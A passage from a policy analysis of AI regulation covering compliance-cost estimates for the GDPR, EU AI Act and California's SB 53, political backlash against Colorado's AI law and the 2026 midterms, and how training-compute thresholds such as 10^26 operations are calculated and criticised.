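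The GDPR also limits the use of personal data, which some firms need to make money. A firm that sells targeted advertising loses revenue when people refuse to share their data, even if the paperwork costs nothing. A transparency rule doesn't deprive AI developers of anything comparable, but a ban on releasing some models would, and a licensing system might.

The lesson about uncertainty probably does carry over. If investors avoid companies whose legal position they can't assess, a vague rule can be expensive even when it requires little, and a strict but clear rule may cost less than it appears to. That supports Amodei's preference for simple rules more than his preference for light ones.

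Weak enforcement makes all of these estimates harder to interpret. Johnson reports that most surveyed firms admitted they weren't compliant with the GDPR at the deadline, and that regulators did not fine websites and their advertising suppliers until the end of 2020. The studies therefore measure the cost of partial compliance, and full compliance might have cost more.

### The disputed price of the EU AI Act

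A widely quoted estimate of the AI Act's cost to the EU economy is €31 billion over five years. Mueller announced it for the Center for Data Innovation in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, when the Act was still a proposal. He added that AI investment would fall by almost 20% and that a small or mid-sized firm using one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Tech Monitor describes the Center as part of a pro-industry American think tank.

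The Center took its raw numbers from a study that CEPS, a Brussels research institute, carried out with partners for the European Commission. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected strongly to how the Center used them. The study had estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of an AI system, and CEPS said the Center had probably multiplied that by a high forecast of all European spending on AI. But the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed were about 10% of the total. The 17% was also for a company that did none of the required work already, whereas most companies at least check that their systems are accurate. Applying the 10% share alone would reduce €31 billion to about €3 billion.

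The €400,000 seems to have a similar origin. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system (a company's documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center probably added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance. A firm that already has such a system would pay much less, and one that builds a second product wouldn't have to start again. But even the low set-up estimate of €193,000 is a lot of money for a small company.

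CEPS was defending its own study and accepts that other researchers could reasonably dispute the 10%. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson comment on the Center's analysis and also criticize the Commission's. All of these figures are forecasts about the 2021 proposal, not measurements of what firms have spent under the final Act.

The €31 billion figure still appears in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an article by the head of DIGITALEUROPE, an industry lobby. Further down, the article gives DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year, or about half the headline figure over five years. Bonefeld-Dahl also writes that a company with 50 workers could face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 if the Act classes its product as high-risk. Her note on the upper figure cites a German industry association's estimates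 of €300,000 for annual operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. These add up to €600,000, so she appears to have counted a yearly cost as an initial one.

Her examples are more useful than her totals. At one manufacturer, animals set off the safety barriers on its machines at night, which stopped production. The company developed an AI camera that could tell an animal from a person, but gave up the project after looking at what the Act would require. If the account is right, the company did hardly any compliance work, and its main loss came from the needless stoppages that continued. A survey of compliance budgets would miss that loss. However, Bonefeld-Dahl doesn't name the company, and a lobby group has a strong incentive to pick its worst cases.

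Late technical standards are a further problem. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on OECD.AI, estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to implement a single standard. European standards bodies were considering about 35 for the Act and expected to finish most of them only months before the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The EU has since postponed that date.

The makers of the largest models face separate duties, with far lower estimated costs relative to what the companies spend. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version then under negotiation. The estimate covered five extra staff working for at least three months on each model, an outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system. The total was about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24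 operations, or 1.34% of the investment needed to build it, and about €1.4 million, or 0.07%, for one trained with 10^26 operations.

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and its method tends to produce a low percentage. It compares the compliance cost with the full purchase price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for the next model, and it leaves out the cost of delay. Its figures still illustrate the fixed-cost argument well. The investment is more than thirty times larger for the larger model than for the smaller one, while the compliance cost is less than twice as high.

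### What would a frontier-only law cost?

The nearest official estimate for frontier developers comes from a federal proposal. Under Biden's since-revoked executive order, the Commerce Department proposed that companies with very large models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, notes that the department expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assume for a lawyer, the reporting would cost each company about $33,500 a year.

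Three trade associations told the department that this was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, suggested between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked three chatbots how many hours compliance would take in the first year and got answers from 280 to 1,140. The chatbots had no data on real compliance, so these were guesses. Official estimates aren't very reliable either. Federal auditors who examined 200 of them in 2018 found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

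The conclusion doesn't depend much on who is right. Wan's highest figure is 0.16% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which SB 53's heavier duties apply, and 0.8% of a $100 million training run. SB 53 requires different documents, so its true cost could be several times higher. Even at ten times Wan's figure, the cost would be under 2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties.

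The contrast with a broad rule is clearest in the total costs. California's privacy regulations require businesses to assess the risks of processing personal data and to let people opt out of automated decisions on matters like jobs and housing. Rinehart reports the state's estimates for both.

| Rule | Businesses covered | Cost for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal frontier reporting (proposed) | Up to 15 | $33,500 to $815,500 a year | $0.5 million to $12 million a year |
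| California risk assessments | 13,082 to 52,326 | $6,768 in the first year | About $207 million in the first year |
| California automated decisions | 13,082 to 52,326 | $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year | About $835 million in the first year |

The California rules cost each business much less than Wan expected a frontier developer to pay, but their total cost is at least 85 times as high. A still broader California bill, AB 1018, would have regulated every automated system that makes important decisions. Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California’s AI oversight bill*, estimated that it would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years, but those figures also came from chatbots. He makes a stronger point about the bill's scope, citing the State Water Board's warning that it might cover an Excel workbook.

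Taxpayers also pay for part of any regime. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, enforcing the bill's whistleblower protections will cost the state's Labor Commissioner an unknown but potentially significant amount.

A mandatory wait before release would probably cost a frontier developer more than paperwork. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, and the government holds it back for 30 days of testing. That postpones about $82 million of revenue, a hundred times Wan's highest estimate for a year of reporting. The company may recover some of that later, and it may spend the month improving the model, but a competitor could use the time to catch up. Two laws that cover the same five companies can therefore differ greatly in cost, depending on whether a developer has to wait for permission.

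### Do exemptions protect startups?

Lawmakers have tried to exempt small companies from these laws. The version of SB 53 before the California Assembly defined a large developer by computing power alone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed adding a revenue test, initially $100 million, to avoid overburdening startups. Startups complain that such exemptions don't fully spare them, but Frazier gives no data to support the complaint.

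They could be right, because costs can reach an exempt company in several ways. Its model supplier may raise prices, release new models later or pass duties on through contracts. A large customer may ask every vendor for the documents that the law requires only from the biggest. A startup that hopes to grow also has to think about the duties it will owe if it does.

The GDPR offers some indirect support. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that even sites that served audiences outside the EU and were not bound by the law reduced their connections to technology suppliers. The 2025 working paper on venture investment adds that young firms often relied on the big platforms to show them how to comply, and that many platforms announced their plans only around the deadline. An exempt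 startup that builds on another company's AI model could similarly depend on that company's compliance plans and learn of them late.

That evidence suggests the effect can happen, but it doesn't establish that SB 53 has caused it. Measuring the law's effect would require comparing startups that build on covered models with similar startups that don't, before and after the law. This can't be done yet for the New York and Illinois laws because neither is in force. The size of the indirect burden on startups is unknown, so it would be wrong to assume it is either zero or ruinous.

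### What it costs to have no rule

Economists have also tried to measure what people lose without regulation, though much less often. Johnson's review describes a survey of Polish university students that put the value of four of the GDPR's data rights at €6.50 per person per month. If all of the EU's roughly 440 million consumers valued them equally, that would be about €34 billion a year to weigh against the lost apps and deals. But students are not typical consumers, and people often say they value privacy more than their behavior suggests.

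A better comparison for transparency rules is the American state laws that require companies to disclose data breaches. Johnson cites a study that found these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1%, so disclosure alone helped, but most of the harm remained. He also cites evidence that publicly reported breaches increased after American medical providers adopted encryption, which suggests that even a precaution that seems obviously sensible can easily fail. Frazier points to current proposals in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to an AI. He thinks people may learn to ignore these reminders, along with more important ones.

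Rules can also help business by settling what is legal. The EU recognizes some countries' privacy protection as adequate, which lets companies send personal data there without special arrangements. According to research that Johnson cites, this recognition is associated with a 6% to 14% increase in digital trade, mainly because of the EU's decisions about the United States. A clear AI law might similarly help a hospital or bank that hesitates to use a model because it can't judge the risk, though this is an argument by analogy.

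There are no past cases of catastrophic harm to count, so we can only estimate how effective a rule would have to be to justify its cost. A reporting rule that costs the industry $12 million a year would pay for itself if it prevented one incident causing $1 billion in damage, the threshold in SB 53, about every 80 years. If a 30-day hold on one model a year really cost $82 million, it would have to prevent one such incident about every 12 years. The California privacy rules, which cost more than $1 billion in their first year, would have to prevent roughly one such incident in that year alone, or an equal amount of the smaller, more common harms they are meant to address.

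## Do broad measures provoke a backlash?

Amodei argues for narrow rules partly by warning of a backlash against broad ones. This warning supports narrow rules only if broader rules draw stronger opposition than narrow ones, and if that opposition undoes more than the broader rules would have achieved. Amodei also assumes that opposition to a broad law would spread and damage narrow laws too.

People use "backlash" for several things. Companies can lobby, sue and fund candidates. Politicians can repeal a law, or stop other governments from passing one. Voters can turn against whoever was responsible for a measure. In 2026 AI companies and American voters often pushed in opposite directions, so evidence about one group is a poor guide to the other.

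### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado is the best example for Amodei's side. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, was broad both in the number of businesses it covered and in what it required of them. It applied to AI systems that help make decisions about education, jobs, loans, healthcare, housing and insurance. According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, the duties on developers and deployers included impact assessments, risk management policies and detailed disclosures to the state's attorney general. Both would also have had a duty of care to prevent discrimination.

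None of those duties ever took effect. Governor Jared Polis had concerns when the bill passed and called for revisions, according to the National Law Review. Legislators couldn't agree on any at a special session in August 2025, so they moved the start date from February 1, 2026, to June 30. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law would force it to make its chatbot, Grok, conform to the state's view of fairness. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, the first federal attempt to overturn a state AI law, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026).

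Three days later a magistrate judge approved an agreement in which the attorney general promised not to enforce the law until the court ruled on an injunction. Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1 and passed it 57–6 and 34–1. Polis signed it on May 14.

The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) describes the remaining requirements. A business must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the business must explain the tool's role within 30 days. They can also ask the business to correct wrong data and to have the decision reviewed by someone with authority to override the tool. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each.

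Lawyers call the new law narrower, and it does demand less. But it doesn't clearly cover fewer businesses, because legislators also removed the exemption for small businesses, although many industries likely to use these tools are exempt, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, an article by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. The heavy duties seem to have caused more opposition than the number of businesses regulated. If that number had been the main objection, legislators trying to satisfy opponents probably wouldn't have ended the small-business exemption.

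Pressure from companies clearly mattered. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry had warned that the 2024 law would deter companies from doing business in Colorado. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. But the lawsuit can't explain all of the retreat, because the replacement reflects the recommendations of a working group that Polis had convened in the fall of 2025, months before xAI sued.

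The federal objection was also only partly about breadth. The Justice Department called the compliance burden excessive, but its complaint focused on the law's subject. The department argued that a company can't prevent unequal outcomes for protected groups without making decisions based on race and sex, which it said would violate the Constitution. A much shorter law against algorithmic discrimination might have drawn the same objection.

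It is harder to say whether the opposition undid more than the law achieved. The 2024 law never took effect, so it achieved nothing directly, but Colorado still ended up with more AI regulation than it had at the start of 2024. If legislators had passed the lighter law in May 2024, with the same seven and a half months before it took effect, it would have applied from January 2025, two years earlier. Starting with a broad law therefore delayed regulation by two years, but only if a lighter bill would have passed in 2024.

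### The EU's postponement

The EU retreated less than Colorado did. In 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, through a package of amendments known as the Omnibus. Industry groups had complained about the cost of the duties, but the technical standards explaining how to comply were also late.

The Act's breadth probably contributed to the delay, though not necessarily by provoking a backlash. The Act covers so many kinds of product that the standards bodies had dozens of standards to consider, a problem that can arise even if every company supports the law. Legislators can deal with unfinished standards by allowing more time, but a later deadline won't satisfy companies that object to the duties themselves.

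### Washington against the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported it, according to EPIC, even though he had signed his state's AI law a year earlier. This is the best evidence that a fight over one broad law can spread, since Polis had struggled with Colorado's rules and then backed blocking other states' rules too. But he had been uneasy about the Colorado law from the start, so he might have supported a moratorium even without that fight.

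Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that the Senate rejected the proposed moratorium on state AI laws 99–1. Amodei's warning about overreach evidently applies to opponents of regulation too. The moratorium would have displaced light state laws along with heavy ones, and state attorneys general from both parties opposed it.

Supporters of federal preemption complain mainly about a "patchwork" of state laws. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a panel in May 2026 that a patchwork could disrupt innovation at a critical time. This complaint differs from the one about broad laws, because fifty light state laws with different definitions and deadlines would create a patchwork, while a single heavy federal law would not. Even a modest state bill can therefore add to the problem that these critics want Congress to solve.

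After the moratorium failed, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days and created a task force to challenge state laws in court. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's evaluation and related work at two other agencies had stalled by May, according to the National Law Review. The order did not itself cancel any state law. As Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the same panel, the power to preempt ultimately lies with Congress.

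The word "onerous" suggests that a light law would be safe from federal challenge, and events up to the spring of 2026 were consistent with that. The Justice Department tried to overturn Colorado's AI law before any other state's, even though Newsom had signed California's SB 53 almost seven months before that challenge. But Colorado's law was also an easier target, because xAI had already sued over it.

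### Did narrow laws escape?

Narrow laws also drew some federal opposition. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation, which the National Law Review read as signaling resistance to state laws that regulate model development. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both regulate it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the three-year preemption in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have applied to state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not to rules on use alone. The draft would therefore have suspended at least parts of the light California and New York laws and left most of a law like Colorado's in place.

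This wasn't exactly a backlash, however. Trahan told Hendrix that she would accept preemption only in exchange for the strongest possible federal standard, and the draft would have put federal duties on the same large developers. She chose model development because she thought a single national standard made sense there. The draft itself drew opposition from supporters of regulation. MeriTalk reported that Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, objected to any attempt to "tie the hands of states".

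The clearest attack on a narrow law came in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future, a political network backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and other technology donors, contributed $8 million toward the defeat of Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, a rival network partly funded by Anthropic, spent $15 million supporting him. By then the RAISE Act covered only large developers and consisted mostly of disclosure duties. The donors may have been punishing Bores for the stricter version that the legislature first passed, but softening the law did not prevent the attack on him.

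The attack also led two donors to withdraw support from Leading the Future. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned $25 million donation after many of the company's employees objected. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
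| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI committees had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. That count combines two industries, so it can't isolate the effect of AI money. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both AI networks had also mostly stopped directly supporting candidates by the general election.

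Donors can't be sure that the politicians they support will adopt their positions. The political network Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, who won Florida's governorship and came out in favor of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. But a minority in the Senate can still block an AI bill because it needs 60 votes to pass, as the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out.

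Election results for legislators who wrote state AI laws did not fit the backlash theory. Manny Rutinel, whom NDTV Profit calls an architect of Colorado's broad law, won a seat in the House. So did Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and also SB 1047, which large technology companies had fought in 2024. Bores, whose law was one of the narrow ones, lost. Three elections can't settle much, particularly in such different districts.

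### Voters who wanted more

Opinion polls show no sign of Americans turning against AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 American adults, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. In February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. In June and July, the figures were 68% and 8%. The small rise could easily be chance. In the summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little.

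Even among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% said the government had done too little, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. In a Fox News poll of registered voters in May, 40% thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

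These questions don't measure what kind of regulation people want. Annenberg asked only whether "the government" had done too little, too much or about the right amount "to regulate artificial intelligence". Someone who wants a ban on chatbots for children and someone who wants licenses for frontier models would give the same answer. Annenberg also asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life. Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy, children's safety and jobs. None of the 13 areas was about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

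The polls therefore don't show that voters want tougher rules on catastrophic risk. If anything, they suggest many voters want government to deal with everyday uses of AI, which would require broader coverage than SB 53 has. People can also want rules while doubting that government will write good ones. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found in February that Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to lack confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively.

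### What the midterms measured

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy, citing an NBC exit poll. Other polls seem to contradict this, but they asked different questions.

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC, October 2026 | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centers |
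| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | How much data centers mattered to the respondent's vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the respondent's vote | 1% named AI |

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports the exit poll figures, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports the October result. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports the finding from Cygnal, a Republican pollster. Someone who must choose a single top issue will usually name the economy or the cost of living, but can call half a dozen issues "major" when a pollster asks about each one separately. Most voters evidently cared about data centers, but very few voted mainly because of AI. Cygnal's respondents did put AI companies and data centers among the industries they wanted Democrats to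 crack down on.

People can object to data centers for reasons unrelated to what the computers inside do. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local votes on data center measures. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental harm when explaining their views and 10% mentioned utility bills, while only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61% between its two surveys, while the share wanting more AI regulation hardly changed.

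The issue probably didn't win many seats. In the August survey, people who opposed data centers were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But this is a correlation, and some of these voters may have adopted their party's position. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, most Republicans also opposed local data centers but still voted Republican. Reason cites an analysis of campaign advertising in which Democrats who featured data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had adopted the same position, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the message.

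Politicians may respond to what they think an election meant, even if they are wrong about why they won. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the AI industry's money. If he is right, the midterms made broad rules politically safer, whether or not AI changed any results.

### Was breadth the cause?

Colorado's law and SB 53 differ in much more than breadth. Colorado's law regulated ordinary employers and lenders, dealt with discrimination when the federal government was hostile to such rules, and left many businesses unsure what compliance would involve. Any of these could have produced strong opposition on its own. The comparison is consistent with Amodei's claim that broad rules attract more trouble, but it can't show how much trouble breadth causes by itself.

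In both California and New York, legislators passed a heavier bill before a lighter one became law. Opponents of the heavier bills may have delayed rules that everyone would have accepted from the start. The heavier bills may also have helped, by making the lighter ones look like a reasonable compromise. Either way, the result would be a light law, so the outcome doesn't show whether the heavier bills delayed regulation or helped it pass. Only the delay would be a reason to avoid broad proposals.

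The evidence is better on whether a backlash against one state's law stops others from acting. On May 1, 2026, the day Colorado's legislators introduced their replacement, Connecticut passed a bipartisan bill with new safeguards on AI in employment and consumer services. In July, Illinois enacted its frontier law, which went beyond California's by requiring annual audits. Colorado's experience may have made legislators elsewhere more cautious about what they proposed, but they could still pass modest rules.

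Public support for broad rules is largely untested, because the people in these polls had lived under very little AI regulation. Someone who tells a pollster that the government has done too little might feel differently if a new law raised prices or delayed a product they wanted. Colorado's 2024 law could have provided some evidence, but its opponents stopped it before voters felt its effects.

A more informative comparison should begin on January 1, 2027, when the New York and Illinois frontier laws and Colorado's replacement law are due to take effect. As of May, xAI's lawsuit was still pending and could delay the Colorado law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). New York and Illinois will regulate a handful of very large developers, while Colorado will regulate many ordinary businesses but impose much lighter duties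 on each than it planned in 2024. If wide coverage provokes opposition even when the duties are light, Colorado's law should meet more opposition than those in New York and Illinois.

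## How does a compute threshold work?

A law that binds only a few developers needs a test to identify them, and most American frontier laws start with training compute. A government that wants to act before a model is trained can't examine the model's abilities, so it has to rely on something it can know in advance.

### From a training run to a legal duty

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest account of how a regulator should use the number. In their scheme, crossing the threshold starts a process:

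1. Before training, the developer estimates how many operations the run will take.
2. The developer compares the estimate with the number in the law. If it is lower, the process ends there.
3. If it is higher, the developer notifies the government.
4. The developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities and assesses the risks. Meanwhile, it may have to take a few precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft.
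5. The results determine which safeguards the model needs. If the tests find little danger, the developer can drop the precautions.

American measures have mostly stopped short of setting safety standards. President Biden's 2023 executive order made companies report their test results but did not define acceptable results. SB 53 likewise leaves the choice of safeguards to developers.

### Counting the operations

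For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

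Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and the usual figure for its training data is 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This amount of compute is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the US threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. A developer can make this estimate before training starts because it has already chosen the number of parameters and tokens.

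Anyone who knows what hardware a developer used can make a separate estimate. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. Multiplying that weekly figure by the number of chips and weeks gives the maximum for the whole run. The true total is lower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A cloud company could check a customer's figure this way without seeing the customer's code.

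Compute is harder to count for the many recent models that use a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only part of the model. Here N has to be the number of parameters used for each token, and counting all of them would overestimate the compute, sometimes by a lot. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complains that governments had not said how to treat such models and recommends counting the operations that went into training all of the experts. She also asks what to do when a company combines several separately trained models in one product, since each could be under the threshold while their total is over it.

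Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They found that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Counting it would also require a new calculation every time another company adapted the model. SB 53 instead adds up all the stages. The difference was small on 2024 figures. Developers were increasing the compute of their largest runs about fourfold a year, so a 10% error amounted to less than a month of growth. But if developers start spending a large share of their compute on later stages, a rule that counts only pre-training will miss much of the total.

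### What a 10^26 run costs

The price of a run depends on how fast the chips work and what they cost to use. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of the advertised peak of an Nvidia H100, and costs $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours, and costs about $140 million. A developer with 30,000 chips would need a little over three months.

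Heim and Koessler estimate the cost at about $70 million. They assumed a price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they call rather optimistic, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap between the two estimates. Their total also implies that each chip does about 7 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Both estimates leave out salaries and the experiments that precede the final run.

Even the lower figure is far beyond most startups and university laboratories, so a compute threshold exempts them without a regulator having to look at their accounts. This is a large part of its appeal to people who want narrow rules.

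### Why regulators chose compute

The scientific case for compute thresholds comes from scaling laws. These are patterns that researchers have found between the amount of compute used in training and a model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are. Loss tends to fall smoothly as compute rises, often following a power law:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from past training runs. If b were 0.05, ten times as much compute would cut the loss by about 11%.

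Governments care about risk, though, and loss is only indirectly related to it. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each link is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. If each correlation were 0.8, to use an invented figure, and compute were linked to risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. That is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but a poor basis for deciding which ones are safe.

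Compute partly makes up for this crudeness because it is inexpensive to calculate and gives a single number. A developer can train a capable model to do badly on a particular test, but it can't easily cut training compute without weakening the model, unless it finds better methods. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that compute is detectable and excludable, and that its supply chain is concentrated. Excludable means that someone can deny it to a user. A government can stop a shipment of chips, but data and algorithms are difficult to withhold because they are easy to copy.

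Other simple measures work less well than compute. A developer can remove many of a finished model's parameters with little loss of ability, so a parameter limit would be easier to evade. The number of users is a good indicator of how far a failure would spread, but nobody knows it before release.

### Where the 10^26 figure came from

Companies and scholars were discussing compute thresholds before any government adopted one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2024) traces several proposals to 2023. In May of that year, OpenAI suggested a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute as a starting point for governing superintelligence. Microsoft wrote that month that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today". Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October, was the first measure to put one into effect.

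The order targeted "dual-use foundation models", which the text in the Federal Register (2023) defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A company can't be sure before training whether its model will fit that definition, so the order also set compute thresholds. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duties would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

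Companies training models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they were protecting the models' weights, and how the models did in red-team tests, in which testers try to make them do harm. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 12 days at full speed. The government would therefore also have learned about machines able to produce a covered model.

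The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26 over 5 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler note that the threshold was meant to cover future models, and that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported training a model with that much compute. The threshold therefore placed no reporting duties on the general-purpose models people were already using. Hooker objects that none of the policies adopting 10^25 or 10^26 had justified its choice.

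The biological threshold shows how easily a compute threshold can fail to identify risky models. By the time Hooker wrote, xTrimoPGLM had exceeded 10^23 operations by a factor of six, and she saw no sign that it was distinctly riskier than earlier models. She also noted that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of its training data. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a threshold made sense for specialized biological tools. There is much less evidence that scaling laws apply to these tools, and they need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many more organizations can build them.

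President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but American legislators still use its threshold, which the order had presented as a stopgap. SB 1047 already included the same figure, and later bills did too. In 2024, Hooker warned that policies are often hard to change once introduced, and cited the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who said the order's initial values had huge "signaling power".

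### A first filter or a poor proxy?

Heim and Koessler think regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, but should generally not use it alone to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. They make an exception for a few precautions. They compare compute thresholds to other crude filters. American environmental officials, for example, first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and do a full risk assessment only if it does. Heim and Koessler think stricter duties should have higher thresholds, and they object less to costly duties when the threshold is high enough to affect only a few rich companies.

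Hooker was head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, a company that sells language models and so has a stake in how governments regulate them. She thinks current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Part of her evidence is how quickly small models have improved. On one public leaderboard, the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters went from an average score of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion.

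This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute to train as one with 176 billion if it trains on 22 times as many tokens. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used as much compute or more. Hooker makes a stronger case when she points to better data, better training methods and new designs, which all let a developer get more capability from the same amount of compute.

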